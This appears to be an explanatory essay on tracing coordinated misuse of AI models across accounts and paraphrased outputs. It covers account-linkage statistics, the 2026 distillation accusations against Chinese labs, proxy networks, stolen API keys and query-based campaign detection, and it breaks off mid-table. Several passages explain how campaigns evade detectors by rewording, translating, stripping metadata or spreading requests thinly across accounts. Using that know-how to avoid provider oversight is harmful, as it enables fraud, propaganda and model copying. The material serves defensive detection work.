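# Tracing Coordinated Misuse of AI Models Across Accounts and Paraphrased Outputs

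## What has to be linked, and what a provider can see

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which run large language models and sell access to them, regularly ban customers who use the models for fraud, covert propaganda or hacking, or who try to copy the models. These customers often work through many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind three efforts to copy its model, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on a cluster of ChatGPT accounts. Tracing coordinated misuse means working out which accounts belong together and which published texts came from them. An operator is the person or organisation behind a set of accounts. A campaign is activity towards one end through several accounts, whether one operator runs them or several act together. Account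 linkage is the inference that two or more accounts belong to the same operator or campaign.

In a hypothetical case, a firm takes money to turn a port town against a planned tram line. One employee opens forty accounts with a model provider and uses them to write a few thousand comments over three weeks. Colleagues reword the comments and post them under three hundred names on a social platform and the local newspaper's website.

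### Three linking tasks

Linking accounts to each other means showing that one operator runs all forty provider accounts. Linking published text to an account means finding which provider account, if any, generated a comment on the newspaper's website. Linking published texts to each other means showing that two comments under different names belong to the same campaign, which an investigator can attempt without access to the provider's records.

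Completing one of these tasks does not complete the others. The provider might ban all forty accounts because they share a bank card, yet never learn where the comments were posted. A researcher might show that comments posted under three hundred names repeat the same points, but not find out that a model wrote them.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it helps to link |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up details, payment, network address, device | Provider | Account to account |
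| Time of each request | Provider | Account to account; text to account, when set beside posting times |
| Prompts | Provider | Account to account |
| Outputs | Provider | Text to account |
| Login and network data of the posting accounts | Social platform | Text to text, through the people who posted |
| Public posts and their times | Anyone who collects them | Text to text; text to account, once the provider compares them with its outputs |

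OpenAI's *US privacy policy* gives a fair idea of what a provider can see. It lists names, contact details, payment information and transaction history. It also lists the IP address (the number that identifies a network connection), browser, device identifiers, time zone, time of each request, and the prompts and files that users submit. Prompts can reveal more than their topic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts that drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. Their users wrote their prompts in the simplified characters typical of mainland China, mostly during mainland business hours.

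This view has gaps. The policy excludes content that OpenAI processes for business customers, including those who use the API, the interface through which other software calls the model. Separate agreements govern that content. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs. A proxy network passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls, so the provider may see the network's payment details instead of those of the network's customers.

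The social platform can see who logged in to post, from where and when, but it can't see the prompts. A little of its data is public. Facebook, for instance, shows the countries from which people manage some Pages, so OpenAI could see that Pages posing as Argentine news outlets had managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan.

An outside researcher can see little beyond public posts. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram. For each message, they could record the text, the time, the number of views and forwards, and the source of anything forwarded. Researchers search such data for suspicious similarities between accounts. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) describes examples such as identical reposting patterns and synchronized posts. Such similarities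 often don't prove that accounts are connected. When OpenAI found an X account reposting images that an earlier Chinese operation had shared, it called the overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection".

Researchers also seldom find out whether the accounts they flagged were coordinated. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated accounts on X, and X had suspended 96.79% of them by the time of the check. The suspensions support the result but don't confirm it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out that suspensions are incomplete and lean towards what platforms already detect.

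Since nobody holds all the evidence, investigators depend on one another's leads. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and open sources alongside the company's own detection tools. OpenAI opened one of its 2026 cases based on a lead from Meta. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an actor the company had banned to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. OpenAI could make that link only because Anthropic had published the details.

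### How far a text can drift

The wording of a published comment may differ a little or a lot from what the model produced. Suppose one of the forty accounts received the brief "write as a local who thinks the tram is a waste and will hurt the shops", and the model answered: "The tram will cost this town forty million, and no shop on Harbour Street will gain a single customer from it." What appears in public could be any of these:

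1. Exact copy: "The tram will cost this town forty million, and no shop on Harbour Street will gain a single customer from it."
2. Light edit: "The tram will cost our town 40 million and no shop on Harbour St will gain a single customer."
3. Paraphrase: "Harbour Street's traders get nothing out of a tram that sets us all back forty million."
4. Translation: "El tranvía le costará cuarenta millones al pueblo, y ninguna tienda de Harbour Street ganará un solo cliente."
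5. New text from the same brief: "My mother has sold bread by the quay for thirty years. Two years of roadworks would finish her."

A lightly edited copy is a near duplicate, meaning that it shares most of its wording with another text. Software that compares strings of words will usually catch it. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the wording or the order. In this example, a word-by-word comparison finds only "Harbour Street", "tram" and "forty million", which many residents may be writing anyway. The comment about the bread seller shares only its subject and its position on the issue with the original.

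The scale describes the distance between two texts, so the result depends on which two an investigator compares. Suppose the model also wrote the bread-seller comment, and someone posted it unchanged. A researcher comparing it with the other public comments would see a new text from the same brief, while the provider would see an exact copy of an output in its own records. Those records give the provider a large advantage over everyone else, but the advantage shrinks when people reword the model's comments before posting them.

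Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how much the drift matters from outside by planting campaigns written by a language model among the real Telegram messages, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to the campaigns. Some campaigns pasted the same text, some paraphrased it and some translated it. Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, spread them out in time or dropped the links. Comparing messages by meaning across languages still recovered the loud campaigns, including translated ones, but missed the quiet ones.

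### Comparing texts by meaning

Comparison by meaning relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that represents a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. A neural network trained on a large body of text produces the list. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

To compute the similarity, a provider multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the length of each list, treated as an arrow in space. Lists that point the same way score 1, and lists with nothing in common score around 0. If each text had only three numbers, the model's tram sentence might be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and its paraphrase (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both arrows have length 1, so the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A comment about the town's football club, at (0, 0.6, 0.8), would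 score 0.36 against the tram sentence.

Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the test flags a pair. In *Rewrite the News*, Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) chose one to study a harmless kind of copying. They looked for sentences in the Slovenian Press Agency's English articles that came from foreign agencies' reports in seven languages. On known cases of reuse, similar pairs averaged above 0.6 and dissimilar pairs no more than 0.4, so they set the threshold at 0.6 and compared articles from the same day. The test flagged 8,432 sentence pairs, but timestamps ruled out 4,428 of them, more than half, because the Slovenian article already existed when the foreign one arrived.

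Results were worse in a further trial on sentence pairs that annotators had labeled as paraphrases or non-paraphrases, where both groups averaged above 0.7. Kuntur and colleagues attribute this partly to the dataset, because its non-paraphrases are often close in meaning, but anyone tracing a campaign will face the same problem. A high score is good evidence that two texts are about the same thing, but weak evidence that one derives from the other. Townspeople who dislike the tram and have never used a language model will write sentences that score as very similar to the operator's.

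### Counting the errors

Suppose the provider runs a test on 1,000 accounts that have written about the tram. Forty belong to the operator, and the counts come out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's accounts | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Innocent accounts | 12 | 948 | 960 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of the operator's accounts that the test catches, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags, here 12 of 960, or 1.25%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign, here 36 of 48, or 75%. Precision matters most to whoever decides on bans, because it is the chance that a flagged account deserves one.

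Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower threshold might catch 38 of the 40 accounts but also flag 57 innocent ones, which would reduce precision to 40%. Precision also falls as the number of innocent accounts grows, even if the detection and false-positive rates stay the same, and a real provider has far more than 960 innocent accounts to test.

The twelve innocent accounts are probably not a random sample of users. Some may belong to a school class assigned an essay on the tram, others to a residents' association whose members share a template. Such similar behaviour by unrelated or legitimate accounts is called benign coordination. Khilar (2026) argues in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that it sets the limit on what a provider can learn from queries alone. In any given week, some group of ordinary users will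 look the most coordinated, and a monitor can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than that group.

### Three measures for comparing methods

A method's robustness to paraphrase is how much outputs can vary while the method still finds the link between them. A claim of robustness means little without a false positive rate, because a test that flags everything also catches every paraphrase.

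False positives need to be measured separately, both overall and for each group affected. In the Telegram experiment, comparison by meaning produced false alarms unevenly across political perspectives. A test with an acceptable average false positive rate could therefore still mistake genuine supporters of one side for a campaign much more often than supporters of the other.

Methods differ widely in their effect on privacy, meaning what a provider must collect, keep and read about people who have done nothing wrong, for how long, and with whom it shares the results. Retrieval matching, which searches a provider's stored outputs for the one closest to a given text, requires an archive of everybody's outputs. Watermarking can work without an archive, because the provider puts a statistical pattern into the text during generation that a holder of the key can detect. In practice, deletion rules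 limit the archive. OpenAI's policy is to remove chats within 30 days after a user deletes them, with exceptions for security and legal reasons, and it may hold the content of banned accounts for longer. If the tram comments surface six months later, the provider may still have the outputs of accounts it has already caught but not those of accounts it missed.

### From the model or from the account

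Showing that a text came from a provider's model is a much weaker finding than showing that it came from a particular account. In *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, Song and Shahabi (2025) define the weaker claim precisely using a hypothetical ledger, a complete log of every prompt and response that has passed through the provider's model. A text is attributable to the provider if it matches a response in the ledger, either word for word or, under a looser rule, after limited changes. A false positive is a text that a practical detector flags without such a match, and a false negative is a text with a match that the detector misses. Song and Shahabi accept that direct access to such a ledger is unrealistic and use it as a standard for judging watermarks. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) addresses how to decide from a finite text whether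 a particular model wrote it, while keeping the risk of false attribution low.

Suppose such a test is positive for one of the tram comments. The provider then knows that one of its customers, out of perhaps millions, generated the text. That customer could be a pensioner who wanted help with a letter to the paper, which breaks no rule. The result doesn't connect the comment to any other or show that a campaign exists.

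A provider that matches a text to one of its accounts also knows that the text came from its model. It can then check the rest of the account's record, including the instructions in the prompt, the payment card, and everything else written with the account. A match can also link public posts to each other. OpenAI traced six posts under six different names on X to a batch of seven that one user had generated with a single prompt. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which deals with AI agents that act online on someone's behalf, therefore aims to recover the originating session and account. A wrong match to an account does more damage than a wrong match to a model, because it points to a particular customer.

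Even a correct match to an account may not identify who is using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes intruders who stole companies' API keys, the credentials that let software use a model on a customer's account, and used one of the keys to run further attacks for roughly three weeks. The records for that key would have led investigators to the company it was stolen from.

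## Linking accounts by technical traces and shared prompts

A provider that suspects the tram firm can start with the records it already keeps on every account. It looks for traces that two accounts share, estimates how often unrelated accounts would share them too, and groups the accounts whose overlap is too unusual to be chance. Finding the shared traces is mostly routine, and mistakes tend to come from the estimates.

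### Building the graph

The provider's software builds a graph in which each account is a point and a line joins any two accounts that share a trace. One of the clearest traces is a payment token, a code that stands in for a card number and lets the provider recognise a card without storing the number. Accounts can also be linked by a shared device identifier, network address or network exit, which is the last machine a request passes through on its way to the provider, such as an office gateway. Sign-up times help as well. If the firm's employee opened forty accounts on one Tuesday afternoon, they would stand out.

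Traces shared by many accounts create too many links. Joining every pair of accounts behind a university gateway with 10,000 accounts would create nearly 50 million lines, almost all of them between strangers. Engineers can instead make the gateway its own point and join each account to it, which takes only 10,000 lines. They can also drop any trace that too many accounts share.

An operator rarely sends exactly the same prompt twice. The employee might ask for a complaint about the tram from a retired teacher, then from a baker, then from a taxi driver. Software can replace the parts that change with blanks and compare the templates that remain. In an approximate example Anthropic gives from the campaigns to copy its model, a prompt casts the model as an expert data analyst and asks for complete, transparent reasoning. Variations of this prompt, which looks harmless on its own, arrived tens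 of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Accounts act in lockstep when they are repeatedly active at the same time. To measure this, the provider can divide a week into 2,016 five-minute windows and record which ones each account is active in. Suppose two accounts are each active in 20 windows. If they chose their windows at random, they would share an average of 0.2 windows. People don't work at random hours, so a fairer comparison assumes that both accounts keep to a forty-hour office week of 480 windows, which raises the expected overlap to 0.8. Fifteen shared windows would still be far more than chance explains. When a script rotates through accounts, one account goes quiet just as the next one starts, so the provider also has to look for regular handovers.

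### How much a shared trace is worth

Two accounts that share a bank card are more likely to belong together than two that share a city's mobile network. Record linkage, the branch of statistics that works out which entries in two files refer to the same person, has a rule for how much more likely. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter gave the rule its standard form in 1969. For each trace, it compares two chances:

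$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{same operator})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{different operators})}$$

A ratio of 60 means that the match is 60 times as likely if one operator runs both accounts as it is if different operators do. The investigator begins with the prior odds, which are the odds that two accounts belong together before anyone looks at the traces, and multiplies them by the ratio for each match:

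$$\text{odds after}=\text{prior odds}\times \text{LR}_1\times \text{LR}_2\times\cdots$$

Suppose a provider has forty million accounts and knows that one belongs to the tram firm. The firm also runs 39 others, so the prior odds that it runs any other account are about 1 to 1,000,000. These figures and the match rates below are invented.

| Shared trace | Chance of a match, same operator | Chance of a match, different operators | Likelihood ratio |
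|---|---|---|---|
| Network exit | 30% | 0.5% | 60 |
| Prompt template | 50% | 0.05% | 1,000 |
| Payment token | 20% | 0.0002% | 100,000 |

If a second account shares the exit and the template, the odds rise by a factor of 60,000 to 0.06. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here is 0.06/1.06, or about 6%. A shared payment token multiplies the odds by another 100,000, to 6,000, which raises the probability to 99.98%.

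The figure is only 6% because most accounts that share both the exit and the template are unrelated to the firm. About 200,000 unrelated accounts use that exit, and one in 2,000 of them, or about 100, will also have sent the template. Only about six of the firm's accounts share both. An investigator who banned every account that shares both would ban roughly 17 unrelated accounts for each of the firm's.

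Matching on the payment token removes nearly all the unrelated accounts, but it also leaves only one of the firm's 39 other accounts on the list. Rare traces give near certainty about a few accounts. A missing match is only weak evidence that two accounts have different operators. If the tokens differ, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.999998, or about 0.8, because most pairs of accounts with the same operator don't share a card either.

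The ratio depends on both the kind of trace and how rare the particular value is. If 400 accounts used the exit instead of 200,000, the chance of a match between strangers would fall to 0.001%, and the ratio would rise from 60 to 30,000. Software usually adds logarithms instead of multiplying ratios, so each line in the graph has a weight. In base-10 logarithms, the prior odds contribute −6, the exit 1.8, the template 3 and the token 5.

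A provider can estimate quite well how often unrelated accounts match, since almost any two accounts picked at random are unrelated. It is much harder to estimate how often accounts run by the same operator match, because the provider has to rely on campaigns it has already caught, and those probably overrepresent careless operators who reused cards and devices.

### From pairs to groups

Once the lines have weights, the simplest way to find groups is to delete every line below a threshold and see which accounts remain connected. This can group accounts that have nothing in common with each other. For example, if one account shares a card with a second, and the second shares a device with a third, all three end up in one group.

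A single wrong line can likewise pull unrelated people's accounts into a group. If the firm's employee once logged in to her sister's account from the office laptop, that line joins the forty accounts to the sister's, and perhaps through the sister's card to the rest of the family's. A safer rule admits an account to a group only if several lines tie it to several members, though this misses the firm's more isolated accounts. I would also want a person to check any line that is the only connection between two groups.

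### When the traces are not independent

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the traces are independent, meaning that unrelated accounts that share one trace are no more likely to share another. This condition often fails for real accounts because one cause can produce several matches.

Suppose the tram firm bought its accounts from an office-software reseller that also serves thousands of small shops. The reseller sends its customers' requests through one network exit, starts each request with the same template instruction about tone and length, and pays for eighty of the shops' accounts with the card it used for some of the firm's. Each trace is as common as before, but all 20,000 unrelated accounts with the template now use the same network exit, and all eighty with the payment token are among those 20,000.

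| Traces shared with the known account | The firm's other accounts | Strangers, if the traces are independent | Strangers, if the reseller causes all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 12 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Exit and template | 6 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Exit, template and payment token | 1 | 0.0002 | 80 |
| Probability that an account with all three belongs to the firm | | 99.98% | about 1.5% |

The correct ratio for the template is now 50% divided by 10%, or 5, calculated among accounts behind the exit. For the token, it is 20% divided by 0.4%, or 50, calculated among accounts that share both other traces. The three ratios multiply to 15,000 instead of 6 billion. The accounts are almost certainly not linked, but an investigator who used the original figures would be almost sure that they were.

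A school class produces the same error when thirty pupils sign up in the same lesson, from the same network, and paste in the same assignment. The graph shows matching sign-up times, network exits, templates and lockstep activity. One teacher caused all four, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Providers can guard against this error by counting how many accounts share a whole combination of traces, instead of multiplying the frequencies of each trace. Where the counts are too small for that, providers can treat all the traces with one likely cause as a single trace.

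### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The largest published cases of account linkage concern distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Copying a competitor's model this way takes a very large number of answers. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average across all three was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use.

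Anthropic names four kinds of evidence for its attributions: matching IP addresses, request metadata (the technical details sent along with a prompt), indicators from the infrastructure, and in some cases reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors. The details differ by company:

- The DeepSeek accounts produced synchronized traffic with identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic thought this suggested load balancing, the practice of spreading work evenly over many accounts. Request metadata then led to specific researchers at the company.
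- Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, and Anthropic says the variety made them harder to recognise as one operation. Here the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

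Shared cards and synchronized traffic link accounts to each other but don't identify the company behind them. The metadata that matched named employees does, and few strangers would match it by accident, though Anthropic doesn't specify which fields it used or whether a customer could have falsified them. The match with MiniMax's product plans is weaker on its own, but it is useful because it doesn't come from the same machines as the other evidence.

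More accusations followed. A letter from Anthropic, as quoted in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to a campaign by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic published larger figures covering five companies:

| Company | Exchanges attributed | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
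|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | over 3,500 in use at the peak |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | no figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 |

The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together. The account counts are also hard to compare, since some cover a peak day and others cover ten days.

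The volume per account varies widely between campaigns. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or around 850 per account. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days, fewer than six per account per day. A per-account usage limit might have caught the Alibaba accounts, but each Moonshot account would have looked like a light user, so investigators could see the scale of that campaign only by linking the accounts.

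The September disclosure has much less information about what those links were. Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts that belong to proxy networks, then tries to attribute them to an organisation. It also describes conduct that would leave strong traces. For example, Alibaba's system added one fixed prompt to each request, and when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic doesn't say whether it used the shared template or the handover to link the accounts.

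Anthropic made all these attributions itself and expresses high confidence in them. It has described the kinds of evidence it relied on but has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot calculate a likelihood ratio or check whether the traces were independent. It also competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for restrictions on chip exports to China. That is no reason to dismiss the findings, but I trust the February attributions more than the September ones because Anthropic explained more of how it reached them.

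### The US advisory and the replies

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting data from American models, including those of OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, since at least late 2024.

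Much of the advisory deals with the same traces. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. StepFun allegedly ran pools of employee accounts and spread requests across them. The agencies also report systems that automatically strip identifying metadata from requests. If the agencies are right, the evidence that Anthropic found most telling in February may be missing from later campaigns.

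The agencies advise providers to compare the timing and behaviour of accounts across whole pools. According to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*, they also recommend watching for accounts whose usage doesn't match what they pay and for new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately. Those two checks suit heavily used accounts but would do little against accounts that send six requests a day.

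Part of the advisory clearly doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's claims. It includes MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had already published, and it cites industry disclosures about proxy networks. SecureWorld points out that the advisory presents no direct evidence for its statement that the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

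The companies have said little in reply. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry sent outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* by the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026). Alibaba had not responded to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

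Chinese officials responded instead, with a foreign ministry spokesperson telling the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Its argument is about whether distillation is wrong and leaves open who ran the accounts. Some researchers outside the companies also had doubts about the evidence. In July, before the September disclosures, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence for an earlier US claim that Moonshot had distilled an American model.

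### One network, several organisations

Most of the companies Anthropic accuses reached Claude through proxy networks, which makes shared infrastructure weaker evidence of a shared operator. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Shared cards, devices and network exits may correctly show that one network controls all of these accounts, but they can't show which customer sent a given request.

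In the September cases, some accounts in the second pool that carried Alibaba's traffic were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, according to Anthropic. An investigator who attributed the whole pool to Alibaba would have blamed it for two competitors' requests. The published totals for each company therefore depend on how well Anthropic separated the traffic within shared accounts, and Anthropic doesn't explain its method.

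A single account can have many users. While looking into biological research, Anthropic found an account that logged in through the same proxies as a banned group of accounts. Its operator was reselling access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer had spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The shared proxies linked the reseller to the banned group, but they weren't evidence about the customer drafting the application.

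For traffic like this, the provider has to link requests or sessions instead of accounts. Suppose a network assigns each request at random to one of its 20,000 accounts. Two requests from the same account are then no more likely to come from the same customer than two requests from different accounts, so a shared account has a likelihood ratio of 1. A prompt template or distinctive request metadata can still separate the customers. When those are missing, the provider can use only the content of the queries.

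Content can also mislead when the customer is a relay, an operator that forwards real users' requests to another company's model. Anthropic says Moonshot showed Claude's answers to people who believed they were using Kimi, Moonshot's own model. One was an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, whose requests contained internal code and working credentials from several firms. Anyone who read only those prompts would have identified the engineer rather than Moonshot, though the engineer had no way of knowing that Claude was involved. A relay's users also write about many different subjects, so its accounts may share few templates even though one company controls them all.

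MiniMax may have been a seller in this market. Anthropic believes MiniMax set up a proxy network through a shell company to collect other people's exchanges with American models. Its evidence is that the service has an undisclosed connection to MiniMax and offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If Anthropic is right, the network's customers supplied training data without taking part in the campaign.

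### Stolen keys

When someone misuses a model with a stolen API key, the activity appears under an innocent customer's account, and the trade in stolen keys is well established. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a black market that resells them and leaves the owners to pay for the usage. Anthropic reports that proxy networks also use stolen keys, so a legitimate company's account can end up in the same pool as thousands of fraudulent ones.

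In the three-week case, the intruders used the victim's key to compromise a French retail chain and probe an identity platform, among other things. A graph built from account records would have linked those attacks to the victim's card and office network. The traces that could identify the intruders are those attached to each request, such as its network address, timing and prompts.

The most useful comparison is with the account's own past. If a key has served one accounting program from one data centre for a year, and then starts sending penetration-testing prompts from a new address at three in the morning, theft is a likely explanation. A rogue employee or a new contractor could cause the same change, so the provider still has to ask the customer. Until it knows the cause, the provider can enter the old and new traffic as separate points in the graph, so that the victim's payment card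 doesn't link its other accounts to the intruders' campaign.

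## Linking accounts by their queries alone

If the provider finds no card, device, network exit or template that the tram firm's accounts share, it can still compare their queries. Forty accounts that keep asking for complaints about one tram line may stand out as a group even if each looks ordinary on its own. Khilar tested how well queries alone reveal coordinated accounts by planting artificial campaigns in real chat logs. The planted campaigns imitate distillation, but the method only looks for accounts whose queries shift together, so in principle it could also detect a campaign like the tram firm's.

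### From single queries to a suspicious group

Khilar's software runs once a week. It starts by turning each query into an embedding, and then builds one fingerprint per account. To do this, it represents each query as an arrow of length 1 whose angle depends on the embedding, and adds up the account's arrows:

$$\rho_a(\omega_j)=\sum_{k=1}^{n_a}e^{-\mathrm{i}\,\omega_j\cdot\varphi(x_k)}$$

Here $\varphi(x_k)$ is the embedding of the account's $k$-th query, $n_a$ is the number of queries, and $\omega_j$ is the rule that turns an embedding into an angle. The arrows for 33 nearly identical queries line up and add to a length of about 33, while the arrows for 33 queries on unrelated subjects mostly cancel, typically leaving a length of around 6. The software repeats this with 300 rules, each sensitive to a different direction in the space of topics.

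Some topics are popular with everyone, so the next step removes what ordinary traffic would produce. The software subtracts the average for queries from the previous four weeks and rescales the remainder by how much ordinary queries vary. This leaves only random noise for an account that asks about the usual subjects in the usual proportions, but an account that keeps asking about the tram still shows a deviation in the tram's direction. Using recent weeks for the average also allows for gradual changes in what people ask about.

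To find accounts that deviate together, the software multiplies the deviations of each pair of accounts and puts the products in a table. It then computes the table's leading eigenvector, which gives each account a weight. The accounts that contribute most to the strongest pattern get the highest weights. The smallest set of accounts that has half the total weight becomes the candidate group.

In its basic form, this calculation can pick out a single unusual account instead of a campaign, because the table includes each account's product with itself. Suppose three campaign accounts each deviate by 4 towards the tram, and a chemistry student deviates by 5 towards chemistry. The campaign's pattern has a strength of 3 × 4 × 4 = 48, and the student's has a strength of 5 × 5 = 25. If half of the campaign's queries were about ordinary subjects, its deviations would shrink to 2 and its strength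 to 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, and the software would pick the student.

Khilar's best detector avoids this by scaling every deviation to the same length and deleting each account's product with itself, which Khilar calls hollowing. In the simplified example, the student's strength falls to 0 because nobody else deviates in the same direction. The three campaign accounts have a strength of 2, even when ordinary queries dilute their traffic.

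The software then scores the candidate group by comparing how tightly its queries cluster at two scales, broad topics and near duplicates. A group that concentrates on one subject without repeating the same text gets a high score. Since the score is a ratio within one group, it changes little when overall traffic grows or drifts.

### Setting the threshold on whole weeks

The provider needs to know what score an ordinary week would produce. Building artificial weeks by drawing accounts at random from the past year would underestimate that score, because it breaks up ordinary groups. Thirty pupils who did the same homework in March would rarely land in the same artificial week, so the threshold would be too low and the next real class would set off an alarm.

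Khilar therefore scores whole past weeks as they happened and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. The history also has to be updated, because when Khilar set thresholds only once, using early weeks, the test raised alarms in 12% of later weeks without a campaign, although the target was 1%.

### The most coordinated group of ordinary users

Khilar calls the threshold the benign-coordination barrier because a campaign has to stand out more than the most coordinated ordinary users. The barrier depends only on those users, so a provider can measure it without having seen a campaign.

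A campaign with a score of 3 would stand out on a service where ordinary groups rarely exceed 2, but it would go unnoticed on one where they often reach 4. The barrier can also change over time on the same service. Khilar compared the strongest shared pattern in each week with the strongest pattern left after shuffling queries between accounts. In the first period of the logs, the real pattern was 1.14 times as strong as the shuffled one, barely more than chance. In a later period, it was 2.22 times as strong.

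If a campaign behaves exactly as some group of ordinary users would, no test on queries can reliably separate the two. Suppose the tram firm's accounts send the same kinds of queries, in the same combinations, as members of a residents' association preparing for a council meeting. A week with the campaign then looks the same as a week with the association, so any test must raise alarms equally often in both. Let $\pi$ be the share of ordinary weeks that contain such an association, and $\alpha$ the share of ordinary weeks in which the provider accepts a false alarm:

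$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{campaign})=P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{association})\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If an association like this is active in one week out of five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the test can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. Even if every false alarm fell in a week when the association was active, the test would flag only 5% of those weeks, and it can't flag the campaign more often than an association that behaves the same way. Better embeddings or a cleverer algorithm can't raise this limit. To do better, the provider would need evidence other than the queries, or a feature of the queries that differs between the campaign and the association. The limit doesn't apply if no ordinary group behaves like the campaign.

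Most campaigns will differ from ordinary users at least slightly, so the provider can accumulate evidence over time. If an average week adds $D$ units of evidence and the limit on false alarms is $\alpha$, the best possible test needs about $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ weeks. With a 1% limit, the numerator is 4.6, so a campaign that adds 0.5 units a week takes about nine weeks to detect, and one that adds half as much takes about eighteen. Khilar's practical version of this test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. It can gain only about 2.2 units in a single week, so even an obvious campaign takes about three weeks to detect.

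### Planted campaigns in real chat logs

The logs come from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. It identifies users by scrambled network addresses, and Khilar treated each address as an account. Khilar designed the method on about a million messages from 56 weeks in 2023 and 2024, using the last 24 weeks for testing. Results from those weeks are probably too favourable, because Khilar kept adjusting the method after seeing them. Khilar therefore stopped changing the method and ran it once on 17 later weeks that were not used to design it.

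Each planted campaign had 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each, so no account stood out by volume. The plain campaigns mostly sent maths problems from a published training dataset. Half of each account's queries in the diluted campaigns were ordinary. Khilar scored each set of accounts with and without the campaign and counted a detection only if the alarm went off with it but not without it.

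The table gives the results for three versions of the detector on the 17 untouched weeks. The multi-group version uses hollowing and scores up to 20 candidate groups instead of one.

| Share of tests that raised an alarm | Basic | Hollowed | Multi-group |
|---|---|---|---|
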